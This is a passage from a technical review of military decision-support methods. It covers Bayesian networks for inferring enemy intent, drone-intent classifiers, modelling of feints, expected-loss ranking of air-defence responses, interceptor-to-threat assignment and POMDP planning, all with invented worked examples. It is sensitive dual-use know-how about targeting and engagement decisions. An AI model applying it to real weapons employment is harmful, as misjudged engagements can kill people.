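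When only armour had been reported, the officers' direct estimates were fairly close to the network's. As reports of anti-tank weapons and mortars followed, the officers' estimates rose increasingly far above the network's. Ten more officers showed the same pattern. Carr mainly attributes the gap to people handling the dependencies between reports badly, but accepts that the officers may have pictured the situation differently from how the network represents it. The gap therefore does not establish which estimates are closer to the truth.

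The same doubt applies to a historical case, Carr's network for the period before October 1973, when Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Over four meetings, a military historian helped simplify the network and supplied the probabilities. Carr and the historian removed political and economic factors, some because nobody could express them adequately as probabilities and others because an Israeli intelligence officer was unlikely to have known about them.

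The network began with a 30% probability of hostile intent. Evidence of an air-defence build-up, mobilised reserves, concentrated forces and departing foreign citizens raised this to 61%. Adding clear intelligence raised it to 66.6%, while the historian's own estimate was 90%. The higher figure fits what happened, but the historian knew that war had broken out when giving both sets of numbers.

There is little evidence that Bayesian methods improve forecasts. Carr cites a 1972 study by Fisk that compared Bayesian and traditional forecasts of a possible Soviet attack on China's nuclear capabilities. The Bayesian forecasts were not significantly more accurate, but they left a clear record of the reasoning, which lets a commander see which judgement to question when two analysts disagree.

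The form of the question also matters. Carr compared three forms: ranking the sources of information by importance, giving likelihood ratios (how many times more probable a report is under one hypothesis than another), and giving conditional probabilities. Conditional probabilities caused the least trouble. Carr recommends likelihood ratios only for people who regularly use ratios or handle uncertain information. People's rankings agreed poorly with the rankings implied by their own probabilities. For example, the historian ranked the departure of foreign citizens last of four signs, but it came second in the network built from the historian's probabilities.

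Brosnan (2006), in *Use of Bayesian Belief Networks for Enemy Course of Action Assessment*, built one network for a conventional battle and another for peace support operations. The peace support network was hard to fill in because the intelligence collection plan covered the enemy's capabilities as well as its intent, and Brosnan had to modify the network. The main problem in the conventional battle was that weather and terrain could change the probabilities even when the enemy's options stayed the same, so a staff would have to keep revising the probability tables during the battle.

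Brosnan suggested preparing a library of network fragments before deployment, but expected it to help mainly in peace support, where events move more slowly. A more general network would need less revision. It could indicate that something was about to happen, but would be less useful for telling detailed plans apart.

### Learning intent from examples

A machine-learning model can learn its parameters from recorded or simulated behaviour, which avoids long interviews with experts, but it then depends on the people who produced and labelled the examples. In *AeroIntent*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated 990 drone flights with five kinds of intent: transit, reconnaissance, probing a boundary, strike and escape. They tested models on flight patterns that were not in the training data.

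The best model, a language model further trained on radar tracks and images, identified the intent correctly in 71.6% of cases. It recognised 94% of strikes but only 24% of probes. A probe can look like a strike until the drone turns back, and a defender that confuses the two may reveal its weapons or waste them. Intent was also harder to recognise early. On a measure that weights each intent equally, the model scored 70% with the full radar history, 59% with half and 44% with a quarter.

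Another system, which used a language model with no training on the task, got 20%, the score expected from random guessing among five equally common intents. Both systems used the same small model with two billion parameters, so the result does not show what the largest models of 2026 could do.

Chen, Mao and colleagues gave every simulated flight pattern the same range of payloads, from nothing to a bomb or missile, so a drone carrying a missile was no more likely to be on a strike than an empty one. This removes one of the most useful clues to a drone's mission. Models must rely on movement instead, and training only on these flights gives them no evidence that weapons matter.

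The test also contained equal numbers of each intent. Suppose one flight in 1,000 over a real site is a strike, and a model recognises 94% of strikes but wrongly labels 5% of other flights as strikes. Only about 2% of its strike warnings would be correct. The 5% is invented, but the example shows why a defender cannot read a model's accuracy as the probability of attack. The best model's scores cannot be read that way either, because they rank the intents and are not calibrated measures of risk.

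In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) use machine learning to estimate what type of aircraft or missile a target is, then apply written rules to label it hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The system got 93% of these labels right on data they had generated themselves. "Suspicious" describes the defender's doubts more than the enemy's plan, so it would need a more precise meaning before anyone could assign it a loss. Bhutia and colleagues also note that earlier studies used different private datasets, which makes their results hard to compare.

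Their system does allow for the enemy changing plans, which simple updating ignores. When new evidence conflicts too strongly with the old, the system stops combining the two and starts again. A Bayesian model can instead include a probability that the enemy will switch plans. If an enemy with no plan to attack has a 2% chance of adopting one each hour, the probability that it plans to attack cannot be below 2% at the start of the next hour, however quiet the preceding days have been. The system can then respond faster when signs of an attack appear.

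### Plans that nobody listed

All these methods divide belief or scores among only the plans they include, so if the real plan is missing, the listed plan that fits the evidence least badly can look almost certain.

Suppose a staff considers two enemy plans equally probable. A report arrives that has a likelihood of 0.01 under the first and 0.001 under the second. The first plan's posterior is:

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.91

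The system now shows 91% for the first plan, although the report was very unlikely under either plan. A third hypothesis, "other plan", can be added with a prior of 0.05 and a likelihood of 0.2. Each of the two original plans then has a prior of 0.475.

| | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 0.475 | 0.01 | 0.00475 | 0.31 |
| Second plan | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.000475 | 0.03 |
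| Other plan | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

The likelihood of 0.2 for "other" is hard to choose, because nobody can definitely predict which reports an undescribed plan would produce. With a likelihood of 0.002 instead, "other" would get a probability of only 2%. It overtakes the first plan only if its likelihood is above 0.095. A system could base this likelihood on a rough estimate of how often such reports occur across many past situations, and show the operator how the answer changes with that estimate.

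Before rescaling the probabilities, the system can also check how well its listed plans predicted the report. In the two-plan example, the total probability of the report was 0.0055. If reports of this kind normally have a probability of around 0.1 under the listed plans, the staff should look for another explanation. The comparison is needed because any very detailed report is improbable, so a low figure alone does not prove that a plan is missing. A high posterior for "other" is also a reason to look for another explanation, but the defender cannot use it to decide what to protect until someone works out what the other plan might be.

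The missing explanation may involve evidence that the software was not designed to use. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* argues that such systems need to "think outside the frame", because relevant evidence may be political, social or psychological as well as physical. Language models might help staffs extend their lists, since *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) reports that such models have shown potential for generating courses of action quickly. The staff would still have to judge how probable each suggestion was and what evidence it would produce.

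If a network gives a listed plan a probability of zero, no later evidence can raise it. Before the 1973 war, according to Carr, Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt could not go to war again until it had bought aircraft capable of deep attack. A network that gave an attack without such aircraft a probability of zero would have kept it at zero, regardless of reports of troops and bridges near the Suez Canal.

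### Feints and decoys

An enemy who wants to deceive the defender chooses some of what the sensors detect. AI/ENCOA included the enemy's use of deception as a risk factor, so deception could change an option's score. But a feint also changes how the other evidence should be interpreted. A model can represent this if each hypothesis includes both the enemy's real plan and what the enemy wants the defender to see.

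Suppose the enemy will attack in either the north or the south, and a drone sees bridging equipment in the north. The probability of this sighting is 0.80 if the enemy is openly preparing to attack in the north and 0.05 if it is openly preparing to attack in the south. If both attacks were considered equally likely before the sighting and the model includes no hypothesis for deception, the probability of a northern attack rises from 50% to 94%.

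An enemy staging a feint in the north would display bridging equipment there just as readily as one preparing a real attack. Suppose the defender then searches there for a field hospital and finds none. An enemy staging a feint may well leave out the hospital, because a hospital is expensive and hard to see from a distance.

| Enemy hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of bridging equipment in the north | Likelihood of finding no hospital there | Posterior |
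|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack north, no feint | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Attack south, no feint | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Attack south, feint north | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Attack north, feint south | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The search lowers the probability of a northern attack from 77%, based on the bridging report alone, to 43%, and makes a feint the most probable explanation. More sightings of bridging equipment would not have helped distinguish a northern attack from a northern feint, because they are equally likely under both. The defender learns most by looking for things that a real attack needs and that are difficult or expensive to fake.

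Leaving out the feint distorts the odds more as reports accumulate. Three separate signs, each as strong as the bridging equipment, would give odds of about 4,000 to 1 in favour of a northern attack if the only alternative were an open attack in the south. If the enemy could stage all three equally well as part of a feint, the odds would stop at about 4 to 1, the ratio of the prior for a northern attack to the prior for a feint.

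Decoys pose the same problem for a single track, so "missile" and "decoy built to resemble a missile" need to be separate hypotheses.

The enemy can also weaken a warning sign by producing it several times without attacking. Egypt caused three major military scares in Israel between December 1971 and May 1973, according to Carr's timeline, with measures such as mobilising reserves and moving bridging material to the canal. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability of attack and thinks that mobilisation has a likelihood of 0.9 if an attack is coming and 0.1 otherwise. A mobilisation then raises the probability of attack to 50%. If the enemy's false alarms persuade the analyst to change the 0.1 to 0.5, the same mobilisation raises the probability of attack to only 17%, even though 0.5 may accurately describe the recent past.

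Carr describes a tool by Stech and Elsasser (2007) that can help analysts find the gaps in a deception. It identifies what a deceiver would have to hide, what the deceiver might simulate, and which observations would give the defender no information. Someone still has to give it a list of possible plans and estimate how often the enemy uses feints. That frequency may change, because an enemy who learns that the defender now distrusts bridging equipment in the north as a sign of attack has a reason to attack there.

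## Theory: how defensive actions are ranked

The posteriors give the probability of each explanation for the unidentified aircraft. To rank its three responses, the air base also needs a number for the loss from each response under each explanation. These numbers must share one scale, even though the losses are as different as wrecked aircraft, dead airline passengers and a morning's lost work.

The expected loss of an action a, given the reports E, is:

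EL(a) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | E) × L(a, Hᵢ)

L(a, Hᵢ) is the loss from action a if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. The losses in the table are invented. Engaging an attacker still has a loss of 10 because the base uses up an interceptor that might miss.

| Response | Loss if attack | Loss if reconnaissance | Loss if not hostile | Expected loss, IFF working | Expected loss, IFF broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | 10 | 20 | 100 | 24.1 | 59.8 |
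| Passive measures | 60 | 5 | 3 | 28.1 | 16.3 |
| Warn and wait | 100 | 2 | 0 | 43.4 | 23.0 |

With working IFF equipment, the expected loss of engaging is:

0.424 × 10 + 0.471 × 20 + 0.104 × 100 = 24.1

Engaging ranks first, even though there is about a 10% chance that the aircraft is harmless. If the base knows that its IFF equipment is broken, that chance rises to 52.5% and engaging drops to last.

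Passive measures rank above engaging once the probability that the equipment is broken exceeds 4.7%. A base that had just seen one friendly aircraft fail to reply would put that probability at 16%. That single failure would be enough to make passive measures the better choice, with expected losses of 25.0 compared with 33.5 for engaging.

### Who sets the losses

The order of the actions depends only on the differences between losses under the same hypothesis. Adding 50 to all three losses under attack would raise the three expected losses equally, so the order would stay the same. Multiplying every loss by ten would not change it either. The staff therefore do not have to put an absolute value on an airliner full of people, but they do have to compare it with a squadron of parked aircraft.

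In this example, that comparison can change which action ranks first. With working IFF, passive measures rank above engaging if the loss from engaging a harmless aircraft is above 139 instead of 100, or if better dispersal cuts the loss from passive measures under attack from 60 to 50. Two commanders who agree on every probability could therefore get different advice if they assign different losses. The software can test for this by repeating the ranking over a range of losses and showing the operator whether the top-ranked action changes.

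Forces usually settle some of these values in advance. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes how each defended asset typically gets a priority before deployment, based on how much it matters to the mission, how easily crews could repair it and how vulnerable it is. The operator may therefore be using priorities set before the battle.

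Another approach lets commanders choose how much each criterion counts. Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026), in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, score each pairing of weapon and threat on the probability of interception, the time to spare and cost efficiency. Their "aggressive" profile weights these at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their "sustainable" profile, for conserving resources, at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In a simulation with intermediate weights, the method achieved 6.5 expected kills against 20 threats, compared with 5.9 for a rule that engages the closest threat first.

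But such a score measures how good a shot is, not how much loss it would prevent. The formula for the probability of interception uses a threat's danger rating only to lower the estimated chance of hitting it. So if two threats are otherwise equal, the more dangerous one gets the lower interception score. Starý and colleagues propose adding the value of the asset each threat is approaching.

### When to look again

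Suppose the base, with working IFF, could find out for certain what the aircraft was before acting. It would engage an attacker, and it would warn and wait if the aircraft was harmless or on reconnaissance. Before it learned the answer, its expected loss would be:

0.424 × 10 + 0.471 × 2 + 0.104 × 0 = 5.2

Without that knowledge, the best the base can do is 24.1. The difference, 18.9, is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most any further report can be worth. The base should not send up a fighter to look at the aircraft if doing so would add more than 18.9 in risk and delay.

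Real reports are imperfect, so they are worth less than perfect ones. With the error rates given earlier, the receiver that detects fire-control radar has a 31% chance of reporting an active radar, in which case engaging is best, with an expected loss of 14.1. Otherwise passive measures are best, with an expected loss of 19.6. The weighted average of these losses is 17.9, compared with 24.1 without the report, so checking the receiver before acting is worth 6.2.

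Listening has value because the result could change what the base does. A second IFF interrogation would have no value if it were certain to get the same answer as the first.

Listening also delays the base's response. If the delay adds the same amount to the loss from an attack whatever the base does next, listening is still worthwhile as long as that amount is below about 14.6. But if the aircraft would come too close to engage during the delay, the base would choose passive measures whatever the receiver reported, at an expected loss of 28.1. Engaging at once would be better, with an expected loss of 24.1. Listening is therefore a good choice only if the responses that the new report might favour will still be possible afterwards. It also differs from "warn and wait" in the table, whose loss of 100 assumes that the base takes no further action before an attack arrives.

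### Assigning interceptors to threats

When several threats approach at once, the defender also has to divide its interceptors among them. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the standard formula, which minimises:

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of threat j, or how much it matters to stop it, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor i destroys it. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the defender sends interceptor i at threat j and 0 if not. The product is the probability that every interceptor sent at threat j misses, if the misses are independent. If one jammer can fool two interceptors, the second adds less protection than the formula implies.

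Suppose two threats have values of 60 and 30, and the defender has three identical interceptors with a kill probability of 0.7.

| Interceptors sent at the threat worth 60 | Interceptors sent at the threat worth 30 | Calculation | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.3 | 14.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 60 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.09 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 60 × 0.027 + 30 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 60 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.3 | 27.0 |

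The best division sends two interceptors to the larger threat and one to the smaller. The software can find it by adding one interceptor at a time wherever it helps most. The first goes to the larger threat and removes 42 units of expected value. The second goes to the smaller threat, where it removes 21, compared with 12.6 at the larger one. The third goes to the larger threat and removes 12.6. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, prove that this method always gives the best answer if each further interceptor sent at a threat gains less than the one before and the gains from different threats add up. Identical interceptors meet this condition. The two launchers described earlier did not, because they differed in which threats they could reach.

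The answer also depends on the kill probabilities. If the probability against the larger threat were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the best division would be one and two.

Each extra interceptor lowers the expected surviving value, so holding fire never scores better under the formula. Here, keeping the third interceptor in the launcher leaves the expected surviving value 12.6 higher. The formula leaves out what that interceptor might be worth against a later attack and the loss from shooting down a harmless aircraft. It suits a salvo of missiles whose identity is clear. At the air base, the software should first use expected loss to decide whether to engage at all.

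### Defending some assets and abandoning others

The formula counts the damage from each threat separately, but an enemy often aims several missiles at one asset. Suppose two missiles are heading for each of two equally valuable hangars, and one hit destroys a hangar. The defender has two interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7. If it fires one at a missile heading for each hangar, it saves neither, because the other missile gets through. If it fires one at each of the two missiles heading for the same hangar, it saves that hangar with probability 0.49. If all four missiles have the same threat value, the formula gives both plans the same score.

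Hosein and Athans call the concentrated plan a preferential defence. It requires the defender to know where each missile will land. They conclude that without that information, the best the defender can do is destroy as many of the most dangerous missiles as possible.

Adding interceptors one at a time can fail when several missiles threaten the same asset, because the first interceptor adds almost nothing by itself. In one example, ten missiles approach an asset, each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8, and a missile that gets through destroys the asset with probability 0.9. The asset survives about 14% of the time with one interceptor per missile and 69% of the time with two. The second ten interceptors raise its chance of survival about four times as much as the first ten.

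Hosein and Athans credit each interceptor with an equal share of the gain from the full set, so that the software does not stop after assigning the first few. The resulting plan gives every defended asset, with at most one exception, the same number of interceptors per incoming missile, and gives the other assets none. They show that this plan is close to the best possible, provided that the probabilities depend only on which asset a missile is approaching.

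### How hard the general problem is

Weapon assignment becomes hard when interceptors differ. Hosein and Athans credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving that this version is NP-complete. Strictly, the result applies to a yes-or-no question, which *Weapon-target assignment problem* (2013) states as whether any assignment reduces the expected surviving value to a given number or less. That page derives the difficulty from Subset Product, another NP-complete problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list multiply to a given number.

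A small case can show the connection. Take the list 2, 3 and 5 and the target 6. Create three interceptors that miss with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, whichever threat they are sent at. Give one threat a value of 36, the square of the target, and the other a value of 30, the product of the whole list. If the numbers for the interceptors sent at the first threat multiply to x, the expected surviving value is:

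36/x + x

This is at least 12, and equals 12 only when x is 6. Software that could always determine quickly whether some assignment reaches the minimum could therefore solve Subset Product quickly. The same construction works for any list, so weapon assignment is hard even with only two threats.

Nobody has shown that fast methods for NP-complete problems are impossible, so NP-completeness does not prove Hosein and Athans's conclusion that the computing time of any optimal method must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, which may differ from those a defender faces.

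Pytlak and colleagues report that the original formula takes at least several tens of minutes to solve for 200 weapons and 200 targets. Recent exact methods, which restate the problem, can efficiently handle more than 10,000 of each if the defender makes all the assignments at once.

One way to restate the problem is to take logarithms, which turn the product of miss probabilities into a sum. The software then approximates the remaining curve with a few straight lines so that a standard linear solver can handle the problem. The solver's answer is the best one for the approximate problem, but not necessarily for the original. Using more lines makes the approximation more accurate.

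Another method, called branch-price-and-cut, treats each possible set of interceptors against a threat as a single option. With 20 interceptors there are more than a million such sets per threat, so the software starts with a few and looks for others that would improve the plan. When it finds no more, the plan may still assign fractions of interceptors, such as half of one to each of two threats. The software then splits the problem into cases that rule out the fraction and searches again. Extra constraints can shorten the search by excluding fractional plans without excluding any that use whole interceptors.

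Approximate methods are faster but don't guarantee the best answer. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), a Bell Labs design for American missile defence, gives NP-completeness as the reason for using them. *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework* (Truter, 2016) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of assignments and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Other researchers train machine-learning models to propose assignments.

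The time available can determine which method a system uses to rank actions. *Decision Support System for Fighter Pilots* (Randleff, 2007) describes software that recommends manoeuvres and countermeasures, such as decoys, to a pilot under missile attack. The exact solver was too slow because the advice had to arrive within a fraction of a second. Randleff instead used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one early on, so that it does not get stuck on the first fairly good plan it finds.

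### Rules and thresholds

Other designs use rules instead of expected loss. Barnes's patent *Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment*, granted in 1999, describes the traditional practice. The software gave each hostile track a threat index. If the index reached a threshold, it ran a trial intercept calculation to find which weapons could reach the target. It recommended the weapons that could do so soonest, even if they had virtually no chance of destroying that type of target. It did not automatically reconsider a target that had turned or survived a shot.

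In Barnes's own design, a hostile track becomes a target when it enters a defensive zone on the map, and the software then runs the trial calculation. One table gives each type of target a priority within each zone, and another lists the best weapons against each type. Staff can inspect these tables before a battle, which makes the software's choices easy to predict. But the priorities give only an order, so a target with priority 1 could be slightly more dangerous than one with priority 2, or ten times as dangerous. The software also still gives the highest-priority target its best available weapon first, so it could leave a second target uncovered, as in the earlier case of the two launchers, even though Barnes lists the problem of multiple targets as solved.

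A designer can derive probability thresholds for each action from the losses. If the aircraft near the air base could only be an attacker or harmless, the losses in the table would make warning and waiting best when the probability of attack was below 7%, passive measures best between 7% and 66%, and engaging best above 66%. These thresholds no longer apply when the aircraft could also be on reconnaissance. With working IFF, engaging ranks first at a 42% probability of attack, because most of the remaining probability is on enemy reconnaissance. If all the remaining probability were on a harmless aircraft, passive measures would rank first at 42%.

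Roux and van Vuuren combine rules with probabilities in a design that runs three levels of models at once. The simplest models flag an aircraft, for example when it enters prohibited airspace or its speed differs sharply from its average. The next level gives each aircraft a threat value between 0 and 1 for each asset, based on measures such as how soon it could reach the asset or how close it would pass. The software multiplies each value by the asset's priority and adds the results. An aircraft with a value of 0.9 for a runway with priority 0.7, and 0.2 for a fuel depot with priority 0.3, gets a total of 0.69. The method requires little knowledge of the enemy, but an airliner on a similar path could get the same total as a bomber.

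The most demanding level estimates the probability that the aircraft will destroy an asset. In essence, the calculation is:

P(destroyed) = P(attack) × P(hit | attack) × P(destroyed | hit)

Their formula has a fourth factor for the combination of aircraft, weapon and attack technique, but as written this factor sums to one over all combinations and does not affect the result. Multiplying the result by the asset's value gives the expected loss if the defender does nothing, which can serve as the threat value in weapon assignment. Because the probabilities depend on details of the enemy's weapons and doctrine that are hard to obtain, Roux and van Vuuren keep this model in the background until it finds a clear match with a known form of attack.

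### Finding options and choosing among them

A system can rank only the options on its list, and the air base's list omitted the best one. That option is to listen first, then engage if the receiver reports a fire-control radar and take passive measures if it does not. Its expected loss, before any added loss from delay, is 17.9, which is lower than that of any of the three listed responses.

If one part of a system generates responses and a separate part judges and selects them, staff can add a new response without rewriting the ranking, or change the losses without rebuilding the list of responses. The generating part can apply hard limits, such as excluding weapons that cannot reach the target in time, and the judging part then compares the remaining responses.

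Some software for defending computer networks takes response plans proposed by an operator or another program and assesses how each would affect the defender's own mission as well as the attack. Disconnecting a server may stop an intruder but also halt the work that the server supports. The same check matters in air defence, where jamming an enemy's radio might disrupt friendly communications. But an operator can reconnect a server after a mistake, while shooting down an airliner cannot be undone, so a method that works well on networks may need much stricter limits before it can select weapons.

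### What the operator sees

The simplest display shows one recommendation. At the air base it would read "engage", which an operator can take in at a glance, but it would hide how close the decision was. A ranked list would show that passive measures came second, though still not by how much. A fuller display could add the expected losses, where they come from and what would change the order:

| Response | Expected loss | Largest part of that loss | What would change the order |
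|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | 24.1 | 10.4 from engaging a harmless aircraft | Falls to second if the chance of an IFF fault exceeds 4.7% |
| Passive measures | 28.1 | 25.5 from an attack on the base | Rises to first if dispersal cuts the loss from an attack to 50 |
| Warn and wait | 43.4 | 42.4 from an attack on the base | Rises to first if the aircraft proves harmless |

An operator who knows that the IFF equipment failed that morning can see from the table why the recommendation is wrong. If the system showed only the word "engage", the operator would have to know already that the software had assumed working equipment. But the table takes longer to read, and a pilot with a missile seconds away could hardly use it.

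Roux and van Vuuren warn that large amounts of fast-changing data can easily overwhelm an operator. They would let each operator choose which models to run and whether to see separate threat lists or a combined one. They also argue that, to sell, a system has to confirm what the operator already thinks. A display designed to agree with operators may win their acceptance, but it would help them least when they are wrong.

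The form of the recommendation matters even more when the system can act on it. In the automatic mode that Barnes describes, the software recommends a surface-to-air missile unit and, after a delay, sends the order to engage unless the operator intervenes. The operator is "on the loop" and has only that delay to find a reason to object. A designer could limit this mode to cases where the top-ranked response stays first across the whole plausible range of losses and sensor faults. When a small change would reverse the ranking, as at the air base, the software could show the two leading responses with the assumption that separates them and require the operator to choose.

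## Theory: planning ahead against an enemy who adapts

When the defender divided three interceptors between threats worth 60 and 30, the third interceptor cut the expected surviving value by 12.6. But if another attack may come before the base can reload, the defender should keep that interceptor whenever it would save more than 12.6 later, on average.

Suppose the later attack, if it comes, will be a single threat worth 60. With a kill probability of 0.7, a saved interceptor would prevent an expected loss of 42. Using it now would prevent an expected loss of 12.6, so the defender should keep it if the probability of a later attack is above 0.3 (12.6 / 42). Keeping a second interceptor as well would never be worthwhile, because it would give up 21 now and add at most 12.6 later as a second shot at the same threat.

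### Working backwards from the last wave

If several more attacks may follow, the calculation starts with the last one. Suppose a defender has one interceptor and expects three waves. Each wave brings one threat, worth 60 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.7. In the last wave there is no reason to hold fire, so an interceptor that is still in the launcher saves, on average:

0.7 × (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20) = 22.4

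In the second wave, firing at a threat worth 60 saves 42 and firing at one worth 20 saves 14. Keeping the interceptor is worth 22.4, so the defender should fire only at the more valuable threat. An interceptor available at the start of the second wave is therefore worth:

0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 22.4 = 28.3

The same calculation gives 32.4 at the start of the first wave. A defender who fired at whatever came first would save only 22.4.

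These figures also imply that the defender should fire an interceptor only at threats worth at least about 40 in the first wave and 32 in the second, but at any threat in the third. But an enemy who worked out this rule could send threats worth 39 in the first wave, knowing that the defender would not shoot at them. The calculation is correct only if the mix of threats stays the same whatever the defender does.

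### Planning without knowing the true situation

The defender in that example also knew the value of each threat. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model for a series of decisions made without certainty about the true situation.

A POMDP has a set of states s, which are the possible true situations, a set of actions a and a set of observations o. The designer supplies three sets of numbers. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the situation changes from s to s′ after action a. O(o | s′, a), an observation model like the earlier ones, is the probability of observing o when action a leads to state s′. L(s, a) is the loss from taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

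The belief, b(s), is the probability that the defender currently gives to each state. After action a and observation o, it becomes:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / P(o | b, a)

This is Bayes' rule with a prediction step added. The software first predicts how the situation may have changed, then updates that prediction with the new observation. The denominator is the total probability of the observation.

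The value equation gives the smallest expected loss over the next n decisions:

Vₙ(b) = minₐ [ Σₛ b(s) × L(s, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) × Vₙ₋₁(b′) ]

The first sum is the expected loss used to rank the air base's responses. The second adds future losses, averaged over what the defender might observe next. When no decisions remain, V₀ is zero. For an operation with no fixed end, designers usually multiply the second sum by a number slightly below one, so that losses further in the future count for less.

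### A combat outpost

A small outpost can illustrate the method with three states. All the numbers are invented, and the losses are for one hour.

| | No enemy nearby | Enemy scouts nearby | Enemy massed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current belief | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Loss from routine guard | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Loss from sending a patrol | 4 | 4 | 70 |
| Loss from full alert | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Probability of a sensor alarm | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

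If there is no enemy nearby, scouts arrive within the hour with probability 0.1. If scouts are already there, they leave with probability 0.2, stay with probability 0.3, and bring up an attacking force with probability 0.5. A patrol changes these three probabilities to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Once an attacking force has massed, it stays where it is.

Over one hour, routine guard ranks first with an expected loss of 3.0, ahead of a patrol at 7.3 and full alert at 10.5. The patrol's benefit comes only in the second and last hour, because it keeps the probability of a massed force at 0.05, while an hour of routine guard lets it rise to 0.25. After routine guard, a sensor alarm would raise the probability to 0.61, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to 0.07. Full alert is better than routine guard in the second hour if the probability is above 0.2, so the outpost should then go on full alert only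 if there is an alarm.

| First action | Expected loss in the first hour | Expected loss in the second hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine guard | 3.0 | 8.3 | 11.3 |
| Patrol | 7.3 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| Full alert | 10.5 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

Looking one hour further ahead therefore moves the patrol from second place to first.

The model also shows the value of better threat detection. With no sensor, the outpost's best plan would still start with a patrol and lose 10.3, so the existing sensor reduces the loss by only about 0.2. A perfect sensor would reduce the loss to 8.0. The best first action would then be routine guard, because the outpost could safely wait for an alarm.

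But if the outpost had no soldiers to spare for patrols, the existing sensor would save 4.2, and replacing it with a perfect one would save another 3.3. The benefit of better detection depends on what else the defenders can do, so a supplier who quoted a single figure for it would need to state which other options the defenders had.

### Why designers approximate

A full plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of observations. With three actions and two possible observations each hour, the outpost has 27 plans for two hours, 2,187 for three, over 14 million for four and about 600 trillion for five. Exact methods keep only the plans that are best for some belief, but even that number can grow too quickly.

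The number of states is another obstacle. If each of twenty tracks has three hypotheses, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Approximations for Adaptive Sensing* (Chong, Kreucher and Hero, 2009) covers software that manages sensors to detect, classify and track objects, and gives the size of the state space as the reason for approximating.

One shortcut assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. For the outpost, this means assuming a perfect sensor, so the software would choose routine guard. With the real sensor, that choice loses 11.3 instead of 10.1. The shortcut also assigns no value to gathering information, since it assumes the information will arrive anyway.

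Another approach is to simulate a sample of possible futures only a few steps ahead from the current belief, then plan again after each observation. This takes far less computing, but the sample may miss rare disasters. If an event has a probability of one in 1,000, a sample of 100 futures will miss it about 90% of the time.

Designers can also separate what the defender knows exactly, such as the position of its own drone, from what it has to infer, so that the belief covers only the hidden part. *Target Surveillance in Adversarial Environments Using POMDPs* uses such a model to plan for an agent that must keep observing a target while limiting its exposure to ballistic fire.

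### Deep Green

A brigade staff faces too many possibilities to list every state and put a probability on every change, so some researchers have tried to keep a tree of possible futures and update it as the battle develops. *Anticipatory Planning with Agents Using Genetic Algorithms and Simulation* (Hill, 2001) presents a prototype in which each branch combines friendly and enemy actions. During the operation, the software simulates forward from the actual situation, compares the results with the plan and recommends replanning where they differ. Hill thanks a fellow doctoral student, John Surdu, who appears to be the army colonel who later managed Deep Green, a much larger project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

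Surdu had served in a brigade headquarters where events often made plans obsolete before anyone could carry them out, according to AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*. Under Deep Green, officers would sketch and describe their options to a program called Commander's Associate. A second program, Blitzkrieg, would simulate what might follow. It would keep distinct outcomes separate, such as one side's rapid defeat, a withdrawal, or heavy losses on both sides, rather than average the results of many simulated battles. During the operation, a third program, Crystal Ball, would use incoming reports to re-estimate how likely each future was and warn the staff when they needed new options.

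The target was to analyse three options for each side and present the results within 30 minutes in the first phase, and within three minutes by the end of the third. Three options for each side make nine combinations at every decision point, and 59,049 possible sequences after five decision points, even if each combination has only one outcome.

Crystal Ball therefore had to remove branches, and it would use the updated likelihoods to choose which ones, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*. Likelihood alone would be a poor guide, because an unlikely future can add more to the expected loss than a likely one. A future with a probability of 2% and a loss of 1,000 adds 20, while one with a probability of 50% and a loss of 30 adds 15. An enemy planning a surprise also wants its real plan to look too unlikely to consider.

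The division of labour reflected what officers wanted. Defense Industry Daily quotes DARPA as saying that leaders in the field generally did not want a machine to generate courses of action, although the agency still planned to sponsor some work on this.

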